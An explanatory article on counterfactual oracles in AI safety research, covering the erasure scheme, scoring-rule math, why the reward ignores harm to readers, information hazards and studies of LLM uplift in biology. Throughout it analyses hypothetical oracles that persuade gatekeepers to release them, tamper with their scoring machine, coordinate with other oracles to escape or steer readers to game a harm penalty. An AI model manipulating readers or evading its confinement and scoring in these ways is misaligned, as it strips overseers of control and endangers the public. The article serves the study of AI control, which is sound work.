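# Harmful content in answers optimized for worlds where nobody reads them

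## How an oracle is rewarded only for answers nobody reads

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the design in 2017 to remove an oracle's motive to manipulate its readers. However, people still read most of the answers, and an answer can do harm without any motive behind it. It may explain how to build a weapon, or give a forecast that would have come true only if nobody had heard it. People may also act on the answer and bring about an outcome they didn't want. If the question asks the oracle to predict a text, the answer may reproduce what a hostile author would have written.

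The basic oracle design predates the counterfactual version. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) describes a confined system that has no physical manipulators and exchanges text messages with its users. A capable enough system could still use its answers to persuade users to give it more power. Armstrong cites role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played the confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. Each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing, but Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five informal games can't tell us much about how often persuasion works, but they show that it sometimes works on people who have a reason to resist it.

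A reward for accuracy gives an oracle a reason to influence readers, even if it does not seek its freedom, when people read the answer before the outcome is known. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a question about a share price one week ahead. Anyone who knows the answer will trade on it, which may move the price away from the forecast or towards it. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, for example, investors may lose confidence and cause the company to fail. A score that compares the answer with the outcome is the same whether the oracle foresaw the outcome or its forecast caused it. The oracle can therefore raise its reward by working out what will happen or by choosing an answer that makes the outcome easy to predict, and the second method may well earn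 more reward.

### The erasure scheme

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of the outputs open to it would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off after every answer, before anyone looks, would remove the attraction of that output. It would also make the oracle useless, since accuracy would earn it nothing either. The counterfactual oracle keeps the shutdown and adds a rare random event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure and write as E. (Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick its answer from a short list that people have prepared.) A single run of the oracle, or episode, goes like this:

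1. People choose a quantity F that an automatic system will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months, and ask the oracle for its value.
2. The oracle outputs an answer o.
3. A random draw decides, with some small probability, that an erasure happens.
4. If it does, no person ever sees o. The automatic system stores o, waits for F to take its actual value f, reads f from a source that people specified in advance, and gives the oracle a reward S(f, o) that depends on how close the answer came. The episode then ends.
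5. If no erasure happens, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only after that do people read o.

In step 5, the oracle receives its reward of zero before anyone reads the answer, so nothing readers do can change that reward. Everitt and colleagues describe the same procedure as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". The answer can affect the world only in read mode, when the reward doesn't depend on what happens in the world. In reward mode the reward does depend on the world, but the answer can't influence the world. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward in either mode by using its answer to change the world.

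Here, "the unread world" means what happens after an erasure, when nobody has seen the answer, and "the read world" means what happens when people see the answer and may act on it.

The people who run the scheme must also find out the real answer to the question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a medical treatment. Asking whether it will work yields useful information only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and passes the result to the scoring system. If people would drop the project after an erasure, the oracle has nothing meaningful to predict.

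### Why the answer describes the unread world

To make honesty the best strategy, the reward in step 4 uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation of F. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that forecasters try to maximize the score under one convention in the literature and minimize it under another. Here a higher score is better.

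The standard example is squared error with a minus sign in front:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Suppose that F has mean m and variance v. Expanding the square gives an expected squared error of o² − 2om + E(F²), where E( ) with brackets stands for an expectation. Since E(F²) equals m² + v, this simplifies to (o − m)² + v, a decomposition that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) proves in its appendix. The expected score is therefore

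−[(o − m)² + v].

The forecaster can't control v, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, but it brings (o − m)² to zero by answering o = m. Because m is a mean, the best answer may be a value that F will never take. For example, if F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the best answer is 6.

Squared error belongs to a larger family. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that any strictly convex differentiable function g yields a proper scoring rule,

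S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

Taking the expectation replaces F by m and gives the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g is strictly convex, this tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the forecaster gets the greatest height by choosing o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives squared error again, apart from a term F² that the oracle cannot influence.

The counterfactual oracle's reward multiplies such a rule by a switch:

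R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability of erasure. The expected reward for an answer o is then

E(R) = p × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − p) × 0,

where the bar means "given that". The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers, so the read world drops out of the calculation. The factor p is a fixed positive number; it scales the expected reward of every answer equally and leaves their ranking alone. What remains is the expected score given an erasure. After an erasure nobody reads o, so o cannot change F, and Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. The oracle thus faces an ordinary forecasting problem with a fixed target, and because S is proper, its best answer is

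o = E(F | E),

the expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer.

The argument fails for an ordinary oracle at the step that assumes a fixed target. When people read the answer before it is scored, both m and v can depend on o, so the oracle can look for an answer that shrinks the whole expression, including the uncertainty that an honest forecaster has to accept.

An invented example shows the difference. People ask an oracle to forecast a company's profit next year, in millions. If nobody publishes a forecast, the profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability, so the mean is 6 and the variance is 4. Readers would ignore a forecast of 6 or 7. A forecast of 0 would scare off lenders, and the company would earn exactly 0. The probability of erasure is 1 in 100.

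| Answer | Expected score if people read first | Expected reward under the erasure scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | −4 | 0.01 × −4 = −0.04 |
| 7 | −5 | 0.01 × −5 = −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 × −40 = −0.40 |

An oracle scored after people have read its answer does best by forecasting 0, which ruins the company. The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 6, because it is scored only in the one case in a hundred when its answer is erased. In that case no lender hears the forecast and the company goes on trading, so an answer of 0 misses the mean by 6 and adds 36 to the unavoidable penalty of 4. Raising the probability of erasure to one half would multiply the values in the last column by 50, but 6 would still score best.

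The oracle's reward does not depend on what happens in the world where its answer is read, so the oracle neither seeks nor avoids effects there. This property is called indifference. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram that shows the actual and counterfactual worlds side by side. In that diagram, the actual world does not influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

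Indifference also makes the oracle's answer easier to interpret. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that a counterfactual prediction is in one respect easier to interpret than an ordinary one. An ordinary predictor has to find a forecast that remains correct once people know it, and nobody can say where such a forecast lies without understanding the world very well. A counterfactual prediction describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. It does not describe what will happen now that somebody has, and the two outcomes differ even in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy simulation of 26 fictional companies.

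People might respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle and reading its answer. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer, E(F | E₁), describes a world in which people have read a forecast. But they wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expectation given that both answers stay hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after an erasure.

The scheme doesn't limit the length of an answer. People can ask m questions in one episode and reward the oracle with I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)). Long answers don't weaken the incentive argument, because the oracle gains nothing from what they might persuade readers to do, but they can expose readers to a great deal of material.

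### The same scheme as supervised learning

Most of this carries over to how engineers train machine-learning systems. Wei Dai (2019) describes the setup as a form of supervised learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, a program compares it with a label (the correct answer for that case), and the training procedure adjusts the system to reduce the difference. An erasure corresponds to the random selection of an episode for training. In all other episodes, people use the output and the system learns nothing from it.

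Wei Dai stresses that the output must have no causal influence on the label, a condition that ordinary supervised learning takes for granted. The output stays in protected storage until the label exists, and the two are then compared using a simple distance measure. People producing the label may see the question but not the output. The label can be a number, such as next year's profit, or a document that someone writes. Training continues for as long as the system is in use so that it can adapt when the world changes, though Wei Dai warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adapts.

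Choosing training episodes at random also helps make them representative of the cases people use, as Paul Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Engineers usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it, and the cases it meets in use may differ from those examples. In Christiano's version, any case may become a training case, and the choice is made only after the system has given its output. If the system cannot predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use, so good behavior on the first implies good behavior on the second. But "good behavior" here means whatever the score measures, which is how well the output matches the label. The guarantee doesn't cover effects on readers, who are absent from every training episode.

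In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never using the consequences of its answers as a reward signal.

### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation of E(F | E) needs some assumptions, and the discussion of harmful answers that follows grants all of them.

- The oracle acts only for the reward of the current episode. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to put to oracles, calls such designs episodic: the oracle gets its reward by the end of the episode, and nobody asks it anything further before then. An oracle that also valued later rewards could use an answer that people do read to make its future questions easier.
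- The scoring machine is secure. Nobody reads an erased answer, but a machine still processes it, and an answer that could tamper with the machine might earn a high score without being accurate.
- The oracle can neither predict nor influence erasure. If it knew that people were going to read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn it the same zero, and the reward would give it no reason to prefer the accurate one. Under the squared-error rule it would even gain by preventing erasures, since an erased answer earns zero at best and usually less.

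Researchers dispute these assumptions, and Wei Dai himself later changed his mind about the scorer's security. But even if all the assumptions hold, an answer can harm its readers, because R contains no term for what happens when somebody reads o.

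## Why the reward gives no protection against harmful answers

Let H(o) stand for the harm that follows in the read world when people read an answer o and act on it. The oracle's expected reward is

E(R) = p × E[S(F, o) | E],

where p is the probability of erasure, F is the quantity in the question and S is the scoring rule. H(o) appears nowhere in this formula. The score comes only from episodes in which nobody reads o, and reading can do harm only in the other episodes. Two answers with the same expected score therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one is harmless and the other would get thousands of people killed. The indifference that removes the motive to manipulate readers also leaves the oracle with no reason to avoid harming them.

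### A slightly better answer that does great damage

In an invented example, a chemical plant has exploded and a committee will write a confidential report on the cause. People ask the oracle to predict the text of the report. After an erasure, a machine scores the prediction against the real report from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). Answer A predicts the findings but stays vague about one technical passage. Answer B gives that passage in full, and anyone who reads it learns how to cause the same explosion elsewhere. The probability of erasure is 0.01, and the last column measures harm in arbitrary units.

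| Answer | Expected score after an erasure | Expected reward | Harm if people read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 | 0 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091 | 1,000 |

The oracle gives answer B. People would give up 0.01 of accuracy to avoid 1,000 units of harm, but the reward doesn't reflect that preference. The oracle would still choose B if it did a million units of harm. More frequent erasures wouldn't help, since p scales the rewards for both answers equally. With p at 0.5, people would read B about half as often, but they would also get about half as many answers overall, and each reading of B would do as much harm as before.

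A real system only approximates the best answer, and a difference of 0.0001 in expected reward might be too small to affect its training. The choice between A and B would then depend on accidents of training, so the reward would not protect against a harmful answer.

### When harm and accuracy go together

The explosion report is a bad case because the same passage raises the score and causes the harm. Harm can also be unrelated to the score. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price of 666 and superstitious investors sell. The oracle gave 666 because it was the expected price, and a better oracle is no more likely to forecast an unlucky number than a worse one.

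Harm may also depend on how the oracle breaks ties. When the question asks for a single number, squared error has exactly one best answer, so no tie can arise. But if the oracle gives a long answer and the scoring machine reads only a number on the last line, every possible explanation above it earns the same reward, including one that persuades the reader to do something terrible. Something other than the reward then settles the choice, such as the order in which the oracle considers its options. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe an oracle that normally cares only about the question in front of it but, when two predictions are equally good, picks the one that helps with its other predictions. They think such an oracle is unlikely but can't rule it out. People can avoid most ties of this kind by reading only the part of the answer that the machine scores.

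When the accurate answer is the harmful one, as with answer B, a more capable oracle is more dangerous, because an oracle that couldn't work out the technical passage would have given answer A. Calling the damage an accident would also be a little misleading, since people asked for the contents of the report and the oracle supplied them. How often this happens depends mostly on what people ask.

### Why subtracting the harm fails

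An obvious repair is to measure the harm after people have read the answer and subtract it from the reward. Let M be the recorded harm and w the weight of the penalty. The reward becomes

R = I_E × S(F, o) − (1 − I_E) × w × M,

where I_E is the erasure switch. Its expected value is

p × E[S(F, o) | E] − (1 − p) × w × E[M | not E, o].

The second term depends on what happens after people read o, so the oracle can once again raise its reward by influencing them.

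Suppose M comes from a national register of explosion injuries, which records 5 units of harm in an ordinary year, and w is 0.001. A new answer, C, predicts the committee's report rather badly but contains an argument that persuades the government to close the office that keeps the register.

| Answer | Expected score after an erasure | Recorded harm if people read it | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
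| A | 0.90 | 5 | 0.0090 − 0.00495 = 0.00405 |
| B | 0.91 | 1,000 | 0.0091 − 0.99 = −0.9809 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0060 − 0 = 0.0060 |

The penalty stops the oracle from giving answer B, but answer C now earns the most. Accuracy counts in only one episode in 100 and the read world counts in the other 99, so the oracle would give up almost a tenth of the scoring scale to lower the register by one unit.

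A better measure of harm would only partly help. If the register counted only the harm that the answer itself caused, A would incur no penalty, and its reward would be 0.0090, compared with 0.0060 for C. But the oracle could also print the dangerous passage together with an argument that leads investigators to blame something else. If that answer scored 0.905 and the register recorded none of its harm, its reward would be 0.00905, higher than A's.

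The repair also restores the oracle's incentive to escape. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an answer that leads people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the episode has ended before anyone reads it. To subtract harm that appears later, people must keep the episode open, and an oracle that had been released could then interfere with the measurement. Even if nobody could tamper with M, the oracle would be steering its readers towards whatever scores well on M, so M would have to capture everything that people care about. Rubi and Johannes equate getting an oracle to use its influence for good with aligning an AI that isn't confined to answering questions, which is the task people chose an oracle to avoid.

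A penalty on the text alone doesn't have this problem. Let T(o) be a number that a fixed program computes from the words of the answer, and let the reward be

R = I_E × [S(F, o) − w × T(o)].

Nothing readers do can change T(o), so the oracle remains indifferent to them. If T gives answer B a value of 1 and answer A a value of 0, and w is now 0.05, B earns 0.01 × 0.86 = 0.0086 and the oracle chooses A.

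But somebody has to write T in advance. If T looks for the names of chemicals, an answer that describes the same procedure in household words gets a T of 0 and earns 0.0091 again. The penalty even gives the oracle a reason to find that wording, because the accurate passage still increases the reward. T misses the harmful answers that its designer didn't foresee. A human reviewer would catch more of them, but if the reviewer's verdict affects the reward, the oracle gains by persuading the reviewer. People can avoid this by using the verdict only to decide whether anyone else may read the answer, though the reviewer still has to read it.

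### How likely is a harmful message that nobody sought?

Researchers disagree about the more dramatic danger that an oracle with no motive to manipulate anyone happens to produce a message that persuades its readers to release it or do something equally disastrous.

One argument is that nothing pushes the oracle towards such a message, so it could only produce one by chance, and the chance is negligible. The number of possible texts supports this. If a successful message had to contain 100 particular bits, a random text would match them about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar idea for their low-bandwidth oracle when they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter answers.

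An oracle draws its answers from texts that score well, not from all possible texts. Most random texts are gibberish, but answers that score well are coherent and well informed, and they may resemble the writing of very capable people. The risk depends on how common dangerous messages are among these answers, which nobody has measured. Even people who raise this possibility say they know of no particular reason to expect dangerous messages to be concentrated there. The case for negligible risk seems sound for a question about next year's profit, because the answer is a single number, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. It is much weaker for a question that asks for twenty pages of somebody's prose, because persuasive writing is common among high-scoring answers of that kind.

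Harmful answers produced by chance are a bigger risk while the oracle is still learning, because an untrained system's answers are close to random and people read most of them. If the oracle needs 1,000 erasures to become accurate and p is 0.01, training will take about 100,000 episodes, and people will read about 99,000 answers from a partly trained system. If each answer they read has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, they should expect about one disaster before training ends, whereas at one in 10³⁰ the risk is negligible.

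The zero rewards could make learning slower still, or stop it altogether. The oracle gets a zero whenever people read its answer, and a simple learning system may treat that zero as a score for the answer. Under squared error, zero is the best possible score, so the system would learn that its answer was perfect. Engineers can prevent this by skipping the learning step in those episodes. They can also train the oracle on past data before anyone reads its answers, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Training it first removes most of the danger from random early answers, though some of the danger returns whenever the world changes. Wei Dai notes that an oracle's errors while it adapts could be malign.

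The oracle might also have a motive after all. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the two designs, imagines a set K of messages, each of which would raise the odds of release for all future oracles, for example because one freed oracle takes power and frees the others. An oracle might reason that similar oracles think alike, so if it gives a message from K, an earlier oracle has probably done so too. In the commenter's notation,

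P(K* | O(K)) > P(K*),

where O(K) means that this oracle gives such a message and K* means that an earlier one did. Giving the message can't change the past, but it would raise the oracle's estimate that someone is about to free it in the moments before shutdown. The oracle would then seek out harmful messages, even though it cares only about the current episode. This requires an oracle that treats its own choices as evidence about events they can't cause. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce an oracle that considers only what its answers cause, but they note that a clever oracle of the other kind would behave identically during training.

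### What "safe" covers

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their two designs are "both safe and useful", as long as each task is episodic and people take certain precautions when they use several oracles. In the abstract, they claim only that the oracles will not manipulate their users into releasing them. Their model supports only this narrower claim. It counts an oracle with no incentive to escape as safe because the only bad output in the model is the one that leads to escape. The model doesn't distinguish among the other outputs.

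The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to output the escape message, although it still can. The low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to escape, but none of its permitted answers would help it do so.

Wei Dai calls the claim of safety "wrong or misleading" in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Besides the trouble with a changing world, he lists four problems that the scheme leaves unsolved, and he adds that other kinds of oracle share them:

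- **Benign induction.** The oracle may come to believe that it is probably running inside a simulation, and that the simulation's operators will at some point change the signal that trains it. It would then give the answer that fits the changed signal, and the operators could choose a signal that makes this answer disastrous on the real Earth.
- **Reward takeover.** A hostile agent in the real world may gain control of the future training signal, and the oracle may predict this.
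- **Safe approximation.** An oracle that can't predict people exactly may predict something roughly like a person, but with values that no person has.
- **Inner alignment.** Training may produce a system that pursues something other than a good score in the current episode.

Under benign induction and reward takeover, the harm comes from accurately predicting a corrupted signal, so a better oracle doesn't help. A better oracle would help with an unsafe approximation, where the harm comes from inaccuracy. If inner alignment fails, the oracle may not be optimizing for this reward at all.

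Armstrong's wording in *Contest* is more cautious than the paper's. He writes that an oracle is not safe in general and that these two designs "seem to be" among the safest. He also offered $1,000 for questions that let people get information out of the oracle without increasing risk. If people have to search for such questions, the design alone can't guarantee safety.

### An oracle that ignores its own influence

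The discussion under Wei Dai's post shows how hard it is to secure even the narrower kind of safety. Wei Dai had argued that an oracle can't cheat a machine that only measures the distance between two stored texts. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the machine is a physical object the oracle might find a way to influence. He thought that making it very hard to hack would raise the same problems as confining the oracle. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't push a system towards hacking the machine, and that the worry belongs under inner alignment.

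Wei Dai accepted this and argued that training should produce a system that tries to match the correct answer, not one that tries to obtain a good reading from the machine. The two behave identically in every episode without tampering, so nobody can tell them apart by their scores. Even a system that tries to match the correct answer could do so by breaking out and changing that answer. He concluded that people need a system that acts as if it couldn't influence the correct answer, even when it can, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

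Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind, and that an oracle can be counterfactual without being consequence-blind. A person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight knows the question is about a fictional world, but may still choose an answer that will impress friends in the real one. Similarly, an oracle could make a prediction about the world where nobody reads its answer, but choose that prediction to influence the world where somebody does.

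The erasure scheme rewards accurate predictions of the world where nobody reads the answer, but it doesn't remove the oracle's knowledge of the world where someone does. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle with no knowledge that it can affect anything. To build one, engineers would have to remove the system's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never infer that machines make predictions. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and it might make the oracle less accurate.

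Other people's oracles cause a further difficulty. If two companies each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each forecast leaves out its own effect but accounts for people reading the other. Rubi and Johannes explain that the forecasts can then settle on a value that is accurate only because people have read it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post similarly points out that erasing one oracle's answer during training doesn't hide the others. The companies could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that all the answers are erased together, but they would have to coordinate.

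Perfect consequence-blindness would remove every motive to manipulate readers, but the oracle in the explosion example would still give answer B because B matches the committee's report more closely. The oracle could withhold B to prevent harm only if it considered what happens when people read it, which a consequence-blind oracle cannot do. The people who write the question and decide who may read the answer therefore have to estimate H(o) themselves.

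## Checking whether the answer would contain dangerous information

Some answers are dangerous because they are accurate. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sets false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious.

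If people ask the oracle what a committee will write in its report, an accurate answer is true information about the report even if the committee is wrong. In an example from Bostrom, Bob follows every instruction in a certain scripture but doesn't know that one of them is to drink sea water. If someone tells him, he learns something true about the scripture, and it makes him ill. An accurate prediction of a mistaken text can also harm readers who trust the text's author.

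Bostrom sorts hazards both by the form in which information travels and by the effect it has, so one answer can belong to several types. A weapon's blueprint is a data hazard, for example, and it also becomes an enemy hazard if a hostile government might steal it. These are the types that an oracle's answer can most easily carry:

| Type | Source of the risk | Example of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
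| Data hazard | Specific details | The exact technical passage from a report on an explosion |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | A forecast that a new kind of weapon will work |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already public | A ranking of a city's weak points, drawn from published documents |
| Enemy hazard | Knowledge that strengthens an enemy | A forecast of where an army will run short of supplies |
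| Development hazard | Progress that gives people new capabilities | A design for a cheap machine with a destructive second use |
| Evocation hazard | The way a text presents its content | A vivid account of a murder where a dry summary would do |
| Psychological reaction hazard | Distress in the reader | The likely date of the reader's death |
| Neuropsychological hazard | Peculiarities of the human brain | A flickering image that triggers seizures |

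The oracle's reward doesn't depend on whether its answer harms readers, so the oracle has no reason to leave out dangerous information. The person who writes the question has to check whether somebody could misuse the answer, whether a design in it might have a danger nobody asked about, and whether reading the text could itself hurt people.

### Could a reader or a thief misuse the answer?

Suppose a water company asks for the findings of next year's inspection of its pumping stations. Its engineers would use the answer to make repairs, but a saboteur would use it to choose targets. The question writer should think about the most dangerous person likely to get hold of the answer, who may be someone the company doesn't know.

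The answer can be dangerous even if public documents already mention every weakness in it, and Bostrom disagrees with the sort of reasoning that would treat it as harmless. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search through them for one that works well. The more successfully defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. An oracle that names the five worst weaknesses has done the attacker's search. Even the question can reveal something, because anyone who sees it learns what the company is worried about.

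Even when no person is supposed to see the answer, the scoring machine may store a copy for months after an erasure, and a thief could read and misuse it. If the thief might also act on the answer before the machine scores it, the oracle can again gain by influencing its reader. People should guard the stored copy at least as closely as the answers they read, and delete it after scoring.

Caution can also do harm. A water company that never asks about its pumps, for example, may not find out which ones are failing. Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He adds that secrecy has often served special interests, and that clumsy attempts at suppression can convince an adversary that the secret is valuable. The check should focus on how much the answer would add to what an attacker can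 already do.

### How much does a written answer help a novice?

Whether an answer would contain dangerous information depends partly on whether the reader could carry out what it describes. The closest evidence comes from large language models, which also give their answers as text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

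Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is too small to show that either group did better, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

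They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they hadn't planned. It estimates that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models reducing success by a quarter or making it more than two and a half times as likely. Some results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

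Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that the models didn't help more partly because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. That would limit what any written answer could do for a novice. The models also often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect advice was frequent, but that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This removes one of the obstacles that held the participants back, though it may not lead to more finished experiments.

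Language models help more with work that people can do at a desk. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

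Other studies have had mixed results. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give a statistically significant result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 527 red teams played the part of attackers across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The help they got from language models was below the study's threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological threats and of least concern for biological ones. Trained scientists also seem to get less help with lab work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

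Dangerous instructions can be unsafe to read even if novices can't follow them. An oracle worth consulting would make fewer errors than a language model from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, their participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, whereas someone with a stolen answer can't ask the oracle what went wrong. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. These obstacles don't protect against a skilled attacker, who may need very little text. Bostrom points out that a suitably prepared developer can sometimes work out the details from a general idea, or just from a demonstration that something is possible.

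### Could the answer contain a danger nobody asked about?

The misuse check works when the question writer can see what might go wrong. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a case where he wouldn't have seen it. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future version of OpenAI's GPT models, to design a cheap, simple fusion power generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. He builds the generator, it works exactly as described, and he shares the plans online, so the world soon has cheap, clean power.

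But he never thought to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to include this. The design is now in wide use, so nobody can withdraw the plans, and someone will eventually work out that it can become a bomb. After that, anyone will be able to build a cheap thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

Wentworth compares such a system to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a table saw because everyone can see how it might cut them. But the main reason to build a powerful AI is to solve problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to notice the dangers in those problems. He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety relies on people asking the right questions.

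One commenter found this too obvious to be worth saying, since no tool is safe in every possible use. The commenter wrote that an argument about risk should show that the harm is likely enough and bad enough to deserve attention. Wentworth answered with a story about an airplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers. He argued that designers who solve a safety problem themselves run the risk of getting it wrong only once, while leaving it to users repeats the risk with every use.

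Suppose each question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a disaster its writer didn't foresee. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The commenter replied that people learn to use dangerous technologies more carefully, so the risk per use should fall. If people ask 1,000 questions a year and the risk halves every year, the expected number of disasters is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. That is reassuring if people can recover from each disaster, but much less so if the first one lets people build warheads in their garages.

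Another commenter called the scenario a story about misuse, which is remedied by controlling who can use the technology. A third pointed out that a bomb maker also needs materials and has to avoid detection. Both are good reasons not to post the plans online, but neither would have helped Wentworth discover that the plans were dangerous. He might have found out by asking how someone could use the design to hurt people, which he could do without first thinking of bombs. With a counterfactual oracle, he would need a version of that question whose answer a machine can score. He could ask the oracle to predict what a panel of safety experts will report after studying the design for six months, although the panel might miss the danger too.

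### Questions that select for dangerous answers

Asking for published work can make the answer less likely to include a warning. A commenter on Wentworth's post supposes that any easy design for a fusion reactor could become a bomb, and that 99% of inventors would realize this and stay quiet. Only the 1% who missed the danger would publish, so a system that predicts published text would reproduce one of their designs without a warning.

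The result depends on how complete the silence is. Let q be the share of inventors who notice the danger, and let s be the share of those who publish anyway and include a warning. The share of published designs without a warning is

(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + q × s].

When q is 0.99 and s is 0, the share is 1. If one in 100 of the inventors who notice decides to publish with a warning, s is 0.01 and the share falls to about one half.

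The wording of the question also matters. If the oracle predicts everything a journal will print next year, it may well predict no reactor design, because most inventors keep quiet. But if people ask what the first published reactor design will say, and score the oracle only if one appears, they exclude every case in which inventors kept quiet. The commenter warns that conditioning a prediction in this way might amplify tiny probabilities of human failure. Asking what inventors would write in their private notebooks would bring back the warnings, but it would also reveal the 990 designs they had decided to withhold.

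The same commenter is more hopeful about information so obviously dangerous that nobody capable of discovering it would share it. Human restraint will keep it out of the published text, so the system won't predict it.

A question can also favor dangerous answers because of the quantity it rewards. One entry in *Contest* proposed having an oracle choose up to seven items from a list of elements and compounds and give a percentage for each. People would use the recipe to make a new material and auction the property rights, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Somebody objected that the oracle could earn a high reward by inventing something obviously very dangerous, because several large governments would then bid to keep it from one another.

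This proposal was for a low-bandwidth oracle, which is rewarded after people have used its answer. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from a high price. But if people ask it to describe the patent that will fetch the highest price next year, and governments would pay most for a weapon, the accurate answer describes a weapon. Before asking for the most valuable, most effective or most discussed item, the question writer should consider whether a harmful one could rank first.

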